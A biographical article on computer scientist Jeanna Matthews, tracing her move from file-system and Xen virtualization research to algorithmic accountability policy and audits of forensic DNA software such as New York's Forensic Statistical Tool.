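# Jeanna Matthews: from operating systems research to auditing algorithms

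## Operating systems and virtualization at Berkeley and Clarkson, 1994 to 2016

Jeanna Neefe Matthews is a professor of computer science at Clarkson University in Potsdam, New York. She trained in operating systems and worked for about two decades on file systems, virtual machines and network security. Around 2017 she began testing software that institutions use in decisions about people, especially software that interprets DNA evidence in criminal cases.

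An operating system is the software that shares a computer's processor, memory and disks among programs; Windows and Linux are examples. Matthews came to the subject after earning a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at Ohio State University in 1994. According to Clarkson University, she then earned a master's degree (1997) and a doctorate (1999) in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Clarkson University (2020) also says that before joining Clarkson she was an assistant professor at Cornell University, where she taught operating systems and computer networking. HITB's *Linux in the North Country* (2002) describes the Advanced Operating Systems class she taught at Clarkson in 2001. She was an associate professor there by about 2008 and held that rank until 2020.

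### A file system that tunes itself

At Berkeley, Matthews worked on file systems, the part of an operating system that decides where on a disk each piece of a file goes and finds it again later. As J. Neefe she was one of six authors of *Serverless Network File Systems* (1996), on spreading the work of a central file server across the computers of a network. A year later she was first author of a paper on a weakness in another new design, the log-structured file system. Matthews, Roselli and colleagues (1997), in *Improving the Performance of Log-Structured File Systems with Adaptive Methods*, tried to keep the speed of that design while removing the conditions under which it became very slow. (Drew Roselli, the second author, would write with her again two decades later, on bias in AI.)

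Before a 1990s disk could transfer data, it had to move its head to the right track and wait for the platter to turn. On the typical disk in the 1997 paper, this took 15 milliseconds, long enough to transfer 75 kilobytes. When a program saved many small files, the disk therefore spent most of its time on positioning. Rosenblum and Ousterhout (1992), in *The Design and Implementation of a Log-Structured File System*, estimated that Unix systems of the day used only 5 to 10 percent of a disk's bandwidth for new data under such loads. Their solution was to collect changes in memory and write them together, in sequence, at the end of a log that fills the whole disk.

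When a program changes a file, the system writes the new version at the end of the log, and the old version still takes up space. Eventually the log reaches the end of the disk, and the system needs large empty stretches to continue writing. Rosenblum and Ousterhout divided the disk into segments of half a megabyte or a megabyte and added a "cleaner", a process that reads several segments containing outdated data, copies the data still in use into fewer segments and frees the rest.

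How much this costs depends on how full the cleaned segments are. Suppose a fraction u of each one is still live. The cleaner reads N segments, writes back N × u segments of live data, and gains N × (1 − u) segments of empty space, which new data then fill. Rosenblum and Ousterhout divided all this traffic by the part of it that is new data:

write cost = (N + N × u + N × (1 − u)) / (N × (1 − u)) = 2 / (1 − u)

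A write cost of 1 means the disk only writes new data. The write cost is 4 with segments half full, 10 at 80 percent full, and 20 at 90 percent. They put the write cost of an ordinary Unix file system at 10 to 20, so the log starts to lose its advantage when segments are around 80 percent full.

The cleaner can pick the emptiest segments, so a fairly full disk need not be slow. In one of their simulations, the disk was 75 percent full but the segments cleaned were only 55 percent full on average. Performance suffers when programs overwrite blocks at random all over a nearly full disk, so that no segment gets much emptier than the others, and leave no idle time for cleaning. Some database workloads do this. Other researchers measured the slowdown in 1993 and 1995, and a public dispute with Ousterhout followed about whether the measurements were fair. Many in the field concluded that the log-structured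 design was interesting but impractical.

Matthews and colleagues wanted to ask how a single file system could do well under both kinds of load, rather than argue about which one was better. Their principle, which they called self-tuning, was that the system should measure its hardware and the work that programs give it, and adjust itself to match. As part of their case, they pointed out that the standard Berkeley file system was still widely used fifteen years after its design, although disk capacity had grown more than a hundredfold in that time. They thought giving administrators more settings would not help much, because people are as likely to choose bad values as good ones.

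The simplest of the four changes they proposed concerned segment size. Small segments are more likely to empty completely before the cleaner reaches them, but using them wastes more time positioning the disk head, so the best size is between the extremes. For a week of recorded traffic from Berkeley's file server, the best size was roughly four times the disk's access time multiplied by its bandwidth. By that rule, the original system should have used segments of 64 to 128 kilobytes instead of one megabyte. A file system could measure its disk and calculate the best size automatically.

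The second change did most to remove the slowdown on full disks. Matthews and her co-authors borrowed hole-plugging from a Hewlett-Packard storage product. Ordinary cleaning must read many nearly full segments to produce one empty one. Hole-plugging takes one of the emptier segments and writes its live blocks into the holes in other segments, so it reads only one segment for each one it frees. These small, scattered writes are slow, so the method is worth using on a full disk but not on a half-empty one. Under random updates, cleaning had the lower cost until the disk was about 85 percent full. Beyond that, its cost rose from below 10 to more than 64, while the cost of hole-plugging stayed below 15. Each time it needed space, the adaptive version estimated how long each method would take per unit of space freed and chose the one with the lower estimate.

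A third change let the cleaner skip reading any segment whose contents were still in memory. A fourth had the system record which blocks programs tended to read one after another and, during quiet periods, move those blocks next to each other on the disk.

The combined write changes cut the total work of writing by up to a factor of four on a nearly full disk, and the read change made disk reads nearly twice as fast. Both figures come from simulations that favoured the new methods. The fourfold reduction came from an artificial workload of random updates that the team built as a worst case. On a recorded week of traffic from 236 client computers, the reduction was at most 20 percent. The read test simulated a programmer who edits a file, recompiles, moves on to other work and later comes back. The time to fetch a block rose gradually from 8 to about 12 milliseconds without reorganization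 and stayed at about 6.5 with it. The same method did little on the recorded traffic, which did not surprise the team, because the recording left out how older files were originally laid out on the disk. The paper is therefore good evidence that a log-structured system's performance need not collapse on a full disk, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary office would notice the difference.

### Repeating the Xen experiments

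At Clarkson, Matthews took up virtualization. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on hardware shared with other virtual machines. A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them separate, and each operating system running on it is called a guest. A company can use a hypervisor to run a dozen little-used servers on one physical machine. IBM's mainframes had offered virtualization for more than thirty years, but it was fairly new on ordinary PC hardware.

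In October 2003 a group led from the University of Cambridge published *Xen and the Art of Virtualization*, which introduced a hypervisor called Xen and reported measurements showing that Linux ran on it at close to the speed it reached on the bare machine. The group also released Xen's source code under an open licence, which let others check the measurements, and Matthews's Advanced Operating Systems class did so as a class project. She and six student co-authors published the result at the USENIX technical conference the next summer as *Xen and the Art of Repeated Research* (Clark, Deshane and colleagues, 2004). They called this "repeated research" and wrote that other sciences respect the practice, while computer scientists mostly report tests of their own software.

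They bought a Dell server to the Cambridge specification for about $2,000. The only difference that mattered was the disk controller, for which Xen had no driver (a small program that lets an operating system use a particular device). So the students first had to adapt a driver, which they contributed to the Xen project.

The benchmarks were the next obstacle. Two of the standard tests in the Cambridge paper came from SPEC, an organization that charged for them and did not publish their details. This made them black boxes, whose outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot, or may not, inspect. The students remarked in passing, "Open benchmarks are nearly as important as open source!" They replaced one test with a freely available program that plays four-in-a-row and wrote their own substitute for the other, a test of web servers.

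Then the students' figures for plain Linux came out far below the published ones. They found the reason only by comparing configurations with the Cambridge team. Linux ran much faster on this machine with its support for multiple processors switched off, and the Cambridge team had used whichever setting favoured plain Linux in each test, to avoid giving Xen an unfair advantage. The students thought this was honourable but also a nuisance, because it made the results harder to repeat.

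Once they had resolved that, they could compare four tests directly. The figures give Linux's performance on Xen as a share of plain Linux's performance.

| Test | Clarkson repeat (standard deviation) | Published in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling Linux | 0.943 (0.003) | 0.970 |
| Database, information retrieval | 0.892 (0.024) | 0.919 |
| Database, transactions | 0.905 (0.020) | 0.953 |
| File server (dbench) | 0.962 (0.182) | 0.957 |

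Xen was a little slower than published on three of the four tests. The gaps were under five percentage points, and Clark and colleagues saw no problem with the original results, but they noted that the gaps were larger than the variation between their own runs. For compiling Linux, the gap was nine standard deviations, so chance in the Clarkson runs is unlikely to explain it, but for the first database test it was barely more than one. The close match on the file-server test means very little, because that score varied by 18 percent from run to run. The database tests mostly crashed on User Mode Linux, an alternative to Xen in the original comparison, and the students never found out why.

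Up to this point the project had confirmed earlier results. It became more useful when the Clarkson group asked whether anyone could run a web-hosting business on Xen. The Cambridge team had aimed for about 100 virtual machines running standard applications, and had shown 128 guests at once on a calculation benchmark. Xen gave each guest its own fixed share of memory, so the Clarkson group worked out that 128 guests on a two-gigabyte machine got 15 megabytes each, too little for a standard web server. At a more usual 128 megabytes per guest, the same machine had room for 15 guests besides Xen's own control system. A hundred guests would have needed more than 12 gigabytes, but the server could hold at most four gigabytes.

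They then tested 1 to 16 web servers under heavy load, counting the requests that each setup answered correctly within 300 milliseconds. Plain Linux, using both processors, performed well even with 16 servers. The performance of Linux on Xen declined steadily as they added guests, whereas the Cambridge paper had shown little loss. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the students' load was much heavier. The students concluded that Xen was stable and could support 16 moderately loaded servers, but they did not expect it to support 100.

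The Clarkson group added two comparisons that the Cambridge team had not made. On a three-year-old PC, Xen's relative speed was only 3.5 percent lower on average than on the new server, but memory limited the PC to three guests. The group also compared the server with an IBM mainframe, valued at over $200,000, that Clarkson had won in a student contest. The much cheaper server was faster on most tests and about even on the web test. However, the mainframe was an entry-level model with a single processor, which IBM had set to waste every other cycle unless the customer bought an upgrade. IBM's figures showed a 16-processor machine moving data several times faster than Clarkson's model. The group acknowledged these limits and added that they had not tested reliability or ease of management, which are a good part of what mainframe buyers pay for.

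The paper concludes that repeating research is too hard to leave as an exercise for the reader. Repetition validates published results and uncovers things the original authors did not look into. It also teaches students research better than reading does, since the class learned more from repeating one paper than from reading more than thirty.

The first of these deserves the most weight because this was close to the easiest possible case. The code was open, the hardware was still on sale, and the original authors answered "many emails". Repeating the work still took three adapted drivers, more than a dozen test scripts, a new web benchmark and hundreds of trials of each test. Repeating a result whose authors had not released their code would have been harder, and often impossible.

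### From performance to security

Matthews and six co-authors wrote *Running Xen: A Hands-On Guide to the Art of Virtualization* (2008), a practical guide for users of the Xen hypervisor. Several of the co-authors were her students. Eli Dow and Todd Deshane had worked on the 2004 replication. According to InformIT's *Jeanna N. Matthews*, a page of author biographies from the time of the book, Deshane was finishing a doctorate at Clarkson and Jeremy Bongio was a master's student there. Wenjin Hu had written his master's thesis on performance isolation, the extent to which a hypervisor can stop one guest's heavy load from slowing down the others. Matthews had also written a textbook of her own, *Computer Networking: Internet Protocols in Action*.

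Isolation matters for security as well as speed, since the guests on one machine may belong to customers with no reason to trust each other. In 2015 and 2016 Matthews spoke about weaknesses in virtual environments at DEF CON, one of the world's largest hacker conventions. Her 2016 talk with R. Bull and K. Trumbull covered three kinds of attack that network engineers already knew from physical networks.

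Guests on one machine typically exchange traffic through a software network switch. This shared switch can be open to attack even if the hypervisor keeps the guests' memory and disks perfectly separate. In ARP poisoning, an attacker sends false replies about which machine holds a given network address, and so receives traffic meant for another machine. The attacker can then read or alter that traffic before passing it on, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. VLAN hopping sends traffic between two networks that share equipment but should stay separate.

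Alongside this, she kept working on how to run virtual machines efficiently. In 2016, twelve years after the class project, she and Dow published a search method for reassigning virtual machines. By then she was also working outside operating systems, and that same year she co-wrote a study of the profiles of fake Twitter accounts.

### The student laboratories

Much of the Xen work grew out of two laboratories that Matthews led at Clarkson, the Clarkson Open Source Institute and the Clarkson Internet Teaching Laboratory. In the 2004 paper, she and the students thanked the members of both for their patience "as we tore apart lab machines". The Open Source Institute was new when Clarkson won its mainframe. In *Clarkson University wins zSeries mainframe from IBM*, Smith passed on a note from Stephen Evanchik, who later co-wrote the replication, describing the institute as an all-volunteer group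 of students working on open source projects. According to USENIX's *Jeanna N. Matthews*, she still led both laboratories while she chaired the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

The mainframe came from IBM's Linux Scholar Challenge of 2001. All six students in Matthews's Advanced Operating Systems class entered and four won, according to *IBM Linux Scholar Challenge*. IBM (2002) ranked Clarkson's average score first among 669 enrolled universities, and three of the 25 winning entries came from Clarkson. One of them, by Dwight Tuinstra, was a working cleaner for a log-structured file system on Linux, the component Matthews had tried to improve in her Berkeley paper.

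Matthews's students also won first and second place in a 2005 coding contest sponsored by the computer maker Unisys. Deshane and Patricia Jablonski won first place with a system that let several people explore large databases together and build on each other's queries, while the second-place team, which included Bongio, had worked on Xen. By then Matthews had advised seven winning entries since 2001, involving a dozen students. She told Lyman, in *Clarkson University wins first TuxMasters invitational*, that students elsewhere often practise only on "toy applications", and that hers worked with more urgency because they knew their code would outlast the grade. Some were considering careers with the companies behind the software they had studied, including IBM, Red Hat and XenSource, the firm that grew up around Xen.

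## ACM policy work and the Data &amp; Society fellowship, 2011 to 2018

In an interview with ACM (2023), Matthews explained why her subject changed. Computing had at first seemed to her "somewhat like a fundamental good", and she wanted to make it faster and more efficient. Over time she saw people also use it for surveillance, manipulation, disinformation and even oppression. She said she no longer wanted to press the gas pedal when she had basic questions about how someone was driving the car.

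She was recalling this about six years after the change and gave no dates. The publication list at Clarkson University fits her account fairly well but suggests a long overlap. Her 2016 study of fake Twitter accounts, with S. Gurajala and three others, appeared in *Big Data & Society*. It followed a 2015 conference paper in which the team used activity patterns to look for fake accounts and described their profiles. In November 2017, she and Eli Dow were still publishing on how to detect overloaded virtual machines.

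Her interest in policy seems to be older than either. In *Statement on AV START Act*, Matthews (2018) said she had been involved in ACM's technology policy effort for more than ten years, which means she started in 2008 or earlier, when her research was still mostly about Xen.

### Offices in ACM

ACM is an international society of computing researchers, teachers and practitioners, and describes itself as the largest of its kind. Much of its technical work happens in special interest groups, each devoted to one field. According to ACM's volunteer record, Matthews was secretary and treasurer of SIGOPS, the operating systems group, from 2003 to 2011, edited its newsletter for two of those years, and chaired it from 2011 to 2015. From 2016 to 2018 she chaired the governing board of all the special interest groups, which also gave her a seat on ACM's executive committee.

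Sources differ on when she left the ACM Council, the society's governing body. Data & Society's *Jeanna Matthews* gives her term as 2015 to 2022. ACM's record shows that she joined in 2015 as a representative of the special interest groups and stayed until 2024.

### The 2017 statement

In June 2016 the US Public Policy Council (USACM), then ACM's policy body for the United States, approved a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability. Algorithmic accountability means making those who build and use automated decision systems answerable for the results. The term was already in use. Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd (2014), in *Primer*, had asked how anyone could hold algorithms accountable when the usual checks on governments and companies did not reach them.

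The working group's first product was a two-page text that USACM issued on January 12, 2017. In *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), ACM listed the concerns behind it, taken from government reports and the news: that job sites might show more high-paying jobs to men than to women, that credit scores might be based on prejudicial data, and that the computer-generated reports judges and parole boards used might be biased against African Americans.

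Matthews was a founding co-chair of the group. USACM published the text without individual authors' names, so there is no telling which parts of it are hers. USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) contains seven principles:

1. Awareness: owners, builders and users of a system should know how it might be biased and what harm that could do.
2. Access and redress: regulators should encourage ways for people to question a decision that hurts them and get it corrected.
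3. Accountability: an institution is responsible for what its algorithms decide, even if it cannot explain in detail how they work.
4. Explanation: USACM encourages institutions to explain both the general procedure and the particular decision.
5. Data provenance: builders should describe how they collected the training data (the past examples from which a program learns) and what biases may have come with it.
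6. Auditability: institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that an audit is possible if someone suspects harm.
7. Validation and testing: institutions should test their models rigorously, and routinely check them for discriminatory harm.

Under the third principle, an employer or a bank cannot escape responsibility by saying that nobody fully understands its software. In the fifth, USACM wanted public scrutiny of training data, but accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system could justify showing the data only to "qualified and authorized individuals".

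The list includes little about what a fair decision would be. In *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, a later article for *AI Magazine*, Matthews explained that the aim was to make human oversight possible, so that people could inspect a system and compare it with their own ethical standards. She noted that societies differ in how they rank values such as individual and collective well-being.

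ACM's European policy committee endorsed the principles on May 25, 2017, and the two bodies reissued them jointly, as ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) records. That September, Matthews, Simson Garfinkel, Stuart Shapiro and J. Smith published a one-page article on the principles in ACM's monthly magazine. They went further than the statement on explanation, writing that an algorithm's logic must be communicable in human terms, however complex it is. That is hard to reconcile with a third principle, for cases where a detailed explanation is not feasible, and the four conceded that explaining large neural networks would need more research.

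### One rejected applicant

Auditability could help an individual job applicant. In her *AI Magazine* article, Matthews cited a recruiting program that Amazon built and then scrapped. The program marked down graduates of women's colleges and résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Suppose another employer used a similar program, and an applicant with that phrase on her résumé got no interview.

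If the employer had kept the model as it stood that day, along with her score, the cut-off and her résumé, an auditor could delete the word "women's" from the résumé, run the model again and see whether she now passed. The other applicants' records would show whether women lost points in general. Without the saved model, the auditor might test a newer version that never scored her.

But she would have to suspect harm first, and she may not even know that a program read her résumé. USACM did not specify who may see the records, how long the employer must keep them, or how big a difference counts as discrimination. The audit would also miss some bad decisions. Matthews borrowed an example from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, about employers who treat a credit score as a sign of responsibility. The records could show that the program used the right score and applied its rules correctly, even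 though the applicant lost the job because of an untested assumption. The seventh principle covers such assumptions.

The larger problem is that the principles were not binding. USACM had no power to make employers follow them, or even keep records. Shapiro, its chair, said in the 2017 announcement that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased results either. Matthews presented them at the opening of a panel in Washington that September. Geoff Cohen, a software investigator, said at the panel that outsiders typically get to inspect a company's algorithms when they want to buy the company or are suing it. Rejected applicants can seldom afford to sue.

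Such a text can give people who already want to act something to work from. Garfinkel, in *A Peek at Proprietary Algorithms*, reported from the same panel that Legal Robot, a startup that analyses contracts, was using the principles as the framework for its public transparency report. ACM later submitted the statement to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, when the agency asked for comments on managing the risks of AI. Matthews said in 2023 that legislators' discussions had started from it "countless times" and that engineers had cited it when arguing for responsible design at work. These examples are decent evidence that people used the statement, but no evidence that it changed any loan or job decision.

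In September 2017, Matthews and her three co-authors wrote that, in their experience, self-regulation is possible only when there is already a consensus on standards. They offered the principles as input to such a consensus, or else as a basis for regulation, much as an earlier code of fair information practices had been a basis for privacy law.

### The fellowship and the Primer

From September 2017 to June 2018 Matthews was a fellow at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute in New York. The institute's *Fellows Program* (2016) describes two aims, to produce rigorous research with an impact and to connect people working on the social, cultural and political effects of data. Earlier fellows had included artists and programmers as well as academics. Matthews worked with the institute's media manipulation team, co-wrote a report on algorithmic accountability, and ended the year with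 a talk on criminal justice software.

The report was *Algorithmic Accountability: A Primer*, which Caplan, Donovan, Lauren Hanson and Matthews (2018) first prepared for a briefing of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning members of Congress. They defined algorithmic accountability as assigning responsibility for harm when automated decisions have discriminatory and inequitable results, and added that an accountable system needs a mechanism for redress. The Primer summarizes other people's research and has no new data. Much of the analysis came out of a reading group that met at the institute in the spring of 2017, before Matthews's fellowship began.

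Its main example is COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe's own tests and an outside validation found that it predicted about equally well for defendants of different races. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analysed its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it was more likely to rate black defendants as high-risk, and among those who did, it was more likely to rate white defendants as low-risk.

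Both findings can be true at once. In a hypothetical example, the police later rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 15 |
| Share of the high-risk who were rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Rated high-risk among those not rearrested | 20 of 50 (40%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
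| Rated low-risk among those rearrested | 20 of 50 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

A high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups, so the program is fair by that measure. But a person in group A who stays out of trouble is about five times as likely to get the rating as such a person in the other group.

Data & Society's Primer attributed COMPAS's higher risk ratings for black people to its training data, which reflected police historically arresting black people at a higher rate. This is probably part of the explanation, but the arithmetic suggests it isn't all of it. If two groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect program can make a high-risk rating equally predictive of rearrest in both and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both. Cleaner data would reduce the disparity only to the extent that arrest records misstate who reoffended.

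The paper's argument about who gets to choose the definition of fairness was stronger. Northpointe and ProPublica agreed that COMPAS should be racially fair but disagreed about what that meant. With no public standard, Northpointe could pick the definition its product already met. Nobody had the authority to overrule the company, and courts kept using the program.

The Primer also covers programs built for one purpose and used for another. PredPol, a service that tells police where to patrol, adapted an algorithm for predicting earthquakes. The Primer objects that arrest data are racially biased in a way that earthquake data are not. In her *AI Magazine* article, Matthews adds that sending police to a neighbourhood changes where the next arrests happen, whereas a forecast does not change where the next earthquake strikes. The program's forecasts therefore help to produce the data that seem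 to confirm them.

Caplan and her co-authors wanted "enforceable policies", beginning with audits before and after a product goes on the market and standard assessments of possible harm. They pointed out that independent auditors had looked for discrimination in finance since the 1970s. They did not ask for complete openness everywhere. Even the little that people knew about how Twitter chose its trending topics had helped coordinated groups manipulate them.

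The Primer also discusses the ACM principles and observes that they left the main responsibility for adoption with industry. So by April 2018 Matthews had co-written a fairly pointed description of the limits of a statement her own working group had started. The Primer calls for enforcement, whereas the 2017 statement mostly offers encouragement. Because the Primer had four authors, this change shouldn't be credited to Matthews alone, but it matches what she said in her own name that summer.

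### Trolls and self-driving cars

Matthews worked with Matt Goerzen and Joan Donovan of the media manipulation team to study trolling as a kind of hacking. For their panel at a New York hacker conference, listed in InfoconDB's *Trolling, Free Speech, and the Hacking of Our Media/Attention Landscape* (2018), they described trolls as "attention hackers" who bait journalists and set agendas. Donovan spoke about groups that feed journalists false information during crises, and Goerzen about hackers who had used trolling to expose security flaws and build public pressure. Matthews discussed how free speech differs from the amplification that platforms and manipulators give to some speech.

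She and Goerzen later borrowed the hackers' distinction between black hats, who exploit flaws, and white hats, who find them so that someone can fix them. Engadget summed up their suggestion by asking whether security researchers could "patch" the media's vulnerabilities. The analogy is useful for spotting repeated tactics but perhaps less so for repairs, because no one can patch thousands of separate newsrooms competing for the same story the way a software company patches its own program.

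The AV START Act, a 2018 bill on self-driving vehicles, was closer to her earlier work on operating systems. It would have let hundreds of thousands of automated vehicles onto public roads exempt from federal safety standards, and advocates estimated that 80 to 85 senators supported it. Matthews was one of 70 people who signed a letter to Congress against it. She told Bigelow (2018), in *Safety Advocates Sound Alarm on Self-Driving-Vehicle Legislation*, that the bill was "basically a blank check to an industry not ready to police itself." In her statement of July 23, she objected that the bill required only a written plan for reducing cybersecurity risks, although researchers had already taken control of a car's steering and brakes over the internet. She wanted manufacturers to document a thorough threat analysis, share data on flaws and attacks, and separate a car's safety systems from its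 entertainment system.

Supporters had an answer to some of this. Amitai Bin-Nun of the group Securing America's Future Energy argued that manufacturers would have to explain to regulators in writing why their vehicles were safe, which would itself create transparency. He also thought that five years for a technical committee to develop standards, though it sounded slow, was faster than the transport department usually managed. Regulators can hold a company to a written safety case. But because the company writes it, the document does much less for security if, as Matthews warned, companies in a rush to market overrate their own engineering.

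In August 2018 she published the essay "Algorithms Could Create an Even Playing Field—if We Insist on It" in *Slate*, in response to a short story by Deji Olukotun.

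## Testing forensic DNA software, 2018 to 2024

That same month Matthews went back to DEF CON, this time to talk about software in criminal cases. Adams, Greco and Matthews's *You're just complaining because you're guilty* (2018) took its title from the answer they thought defendants could expect if they reported a bug in the software that had incriminated them. Nathan Adams, who reviews DNA evidence for a consulting firm in Ohio, demonstrated what he had found in the code of a program from New York City's crime laboratory. Jerome Greco, a public defender, covered other police technology, and Matthews explained why open source code is not enough by itself.

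The New York program did probabilistic genotyping, which means estimating statistically whether a person's DNA is part of a mixed or degraded sample.

### Likelihood ratios

The New York lab compared DNA at 15 locations on the genome where a short pattern repeats. The number of repeats, called an allele, varies between people. Everyone has two alleles per location, one from each parent, so a clean sample from one person shows at most 30 alleles, as Judge Mark Dwyer explained in New York Supreme Court's *People v. Thompson* (2019). A sample from three people can show 90, often with nothing to indicate which belong together. Small or old samples are even harder to interpret because some alleles fail to show up (drop-out) and stray ones appear (drop-in).

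Analysts used to call such samples inconclusive, or say that a suspect "could not be excluded". Probabilistic genotyping software produces a number instead:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the evidence if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 points towards the suspect, and one below 1 points away. The software works out a ratio for each location and multiplies these ratios together. New York's lab then described a result of 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the suspect having contributed, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

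Suppose three locations give ratios of 8, 5 and 0.2. The suspect fits the first two well and the third badly, perhaps because he has an allele that the sample lacks. The product is 8, or "limited" support. If the software leaves out the third location, the only one in his favour, the product rises to 40, or "moderate" support, and the case against him looks five times stronger.

A likelihood ratio of 40 does not mean the odds are 40 to 1 that the DNA is the suspect's. If there were no other evidence and 1,000 other people could equally well have left it, the chance that it was his would be about 4 percent. Calderwood reports in *A 2018-19 Magic Grant Profile* that Matthews's group often found journalists mistaking the ratio for the odds.

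### The Forensic Statistical Tool

The program in Adams's demonstration was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed it in 2010, began using it on cases in April 2011 and replaced it with a commercial program, STRmix, in January 2017. The lab estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases. Defence lawyers repeatedly asked to see the source code, but the lab refused, saying it was proprietary.

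FST's code became public through the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson for gun possession. FST gave ratios of 156 and 66 million for DNA on two guns. In June 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni let the defence examine the program under a protective order, which barred the defence from sharing what it saw. Adams reviewed the program for Johnson's lawyers. According to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, he found that FST dropped data from its calculations in ways users would not necessarily notice. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before a hearing on whether the court should admit it, but Johnson still pleaded guilty. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the order at the request of ProPublica, which put the code online.

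The function that dropped the data added up how common the sample's alleles were in each of four population groups. If the total at a location reached 97 percent in any group, FST ignored that location for all four. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, describes this as a workaround. The totals sometimes exceeded 100 percent, which should be impossible, and the lab discarded locations with totals near the limit instead of dealing openly with the cause.

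When a sample contains nearly all the common alleles at a location, most people fit it. If the sample's alleles make up 97 percent of those in a population, about 94 percent of its members (0.97 × 0.97) have only alleles found in the sample. FST discarded the result at such a location whether or not the suspect fit, even though a misfit can count for a good deal in his favour, while a fit usually counts for little against him.

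The lab had made the change soon after the 2011 launch, when its staff found a mathematical problem and took FST offline to recode it. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017) reports that the lab ran a "performance check" on the new version but not a second full validation study. The lab did not tell the state's forensic science commission, which had approved the original. Eugene Lien, the lab's assistant director, said in a 2017 affidavit that this was unnecessary because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". The lab called Adams's criticisms stylistic, and its lawyer told Caproni that the lab would continue to defend FST.

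### The 2019 test

In May 2018 the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, a joint venture of Columbia and Stanford, awarded a team led by Matthews $75,000 to find out when, why and by how much DNA programs disagree. The Brown Institute's *Decoding Differences in DNA Forensic Software* opens with the murder trial of Oral Nicholas Hillary, in which one program incriminated Hillary and another cleared him. The killing took place in Potsdam, where Matthews teaches.

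The team included Adams, the Wright State University biologist Dan Krane, the statistician David Madigan and the journalist Surya Mattu. Jessica Goldthwaite of the Legal Aid Society had questioned experts in the main New York hearing on FST. Clinton Hughes, a co-author of the first paper, had also fought FST at Legal Aid and was at Brooklyn Defender Services by 2019. According to the Legal Aid Society, he had led the lawyers who kept STRmix evidence out of the Hillary trial. Clarkson students did much of the testing.

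They ran two copies of the published code on a virtual machine, one with the data-dropping function and one without it. The second copy stood in for the version the state had approved, whose code is still not public. FST worked only through a web browser, so they wrote scripts to feed it cases. The samples were 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three people, which the medical examiner's office had made for its own validation study. The office had never published these data, but defence lawyers had obtained them on paper through litigation, then scanned them and typed some of them in.

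The function removed at least one location from 104 of the 439 mixtures, or 23.7 percent. The team compared all 439 mixtures with their actual contributors, and 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed.

| | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Changes of verbal label | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Moved to the wrong side of 1 | 3 | 5 |
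| Moved to the right side of 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first finding is hard to reconcile with Lien's affidavit. Even if the formula for each location stayed the same, the lab's sworn testimony and published papers had described a method without this step, and the step altered almost a quarter of the lab's own test samples. Rerunning the validation study would have revealed this.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Matthews and colleagues write that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, meaning a ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute. The ratios for non-contributors did drift upward, but most stayed far below 1. By their own count of verbal labels, FST produced 23 false inclusions both with and without the function, though not for all the same people. Five results moved into inclusion, four moved out, and one more moved between inclusion and exactly 1. Among true contributors,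 the function weakened the label 24 times and strengthened it 12 times, which on balance would have helped guilty defendants.

The figures also do not give an overall error rate, because the team chose the 40 mixtures for having triggered the function. False inclusions made up 0.08 percent of these comparisons, against 0.03 percent in the lab's validation study. The function cannot explain the difference, because the number of false inclusions was the same with it turned off.

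Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) also found mixed results in a separate test, reported in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*. They built a near copy of FST and applied it to simulated three-person mixtures. Dropping a location favoured the defendant on average when the sample showed six alleles there, and hurt the defendant when it showed five. Dropping a location usually helped people with rare alleles and often hurt people with common ones. Two of the co-authors, John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright, helped develop STRmix.

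Matthews's team found no sign that the lab meant to disadvantage defendants. The team criticized "sloppy fixes" and the failure to disclose them, and the evidence for that criticism is good. A defendant whose likelihood ratio had moved from below 1 to above 1, in the prosecution's favor, could not have known that the program had discarded any data.

### Comparing three programs

When New York switched to STRmix, defendants lost the access they had just won, because STRmix was also proprietary. Matthews told Calderwood it was "like a game of whack-a-mole". For the next study, her group paired FST with two open-source programs used in Europe, LRmix and EuroForMix.

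In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree* (2020), Matthews, Northup and colleagues ran FST, LRmix and EuroForMix on the lab's validation mixtures, with about 1,200 results for contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors. They first used each program's default settings, then matched the settings of LRmix and EuroForMix to FST's as closely as they could. On average, all three programs gave contributors likelihood ratios above 1 and non-contributors ratios below 1. But LRmix gave non-contributors lower ratios than FST did, and EuroForMix gave them higher ones.

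The differences between the averages were statistically significant in every pairing, but with samples this large, even a trivial difference would be. The F statistic, which compares the variation between programs with the variation within each, is more informative. It fell from above 8,000 at the default settings to below 100 once the settings matched. This drop suggests that most of the disagreement came from the settings, although the team concluded that the programs differ fundamentally.

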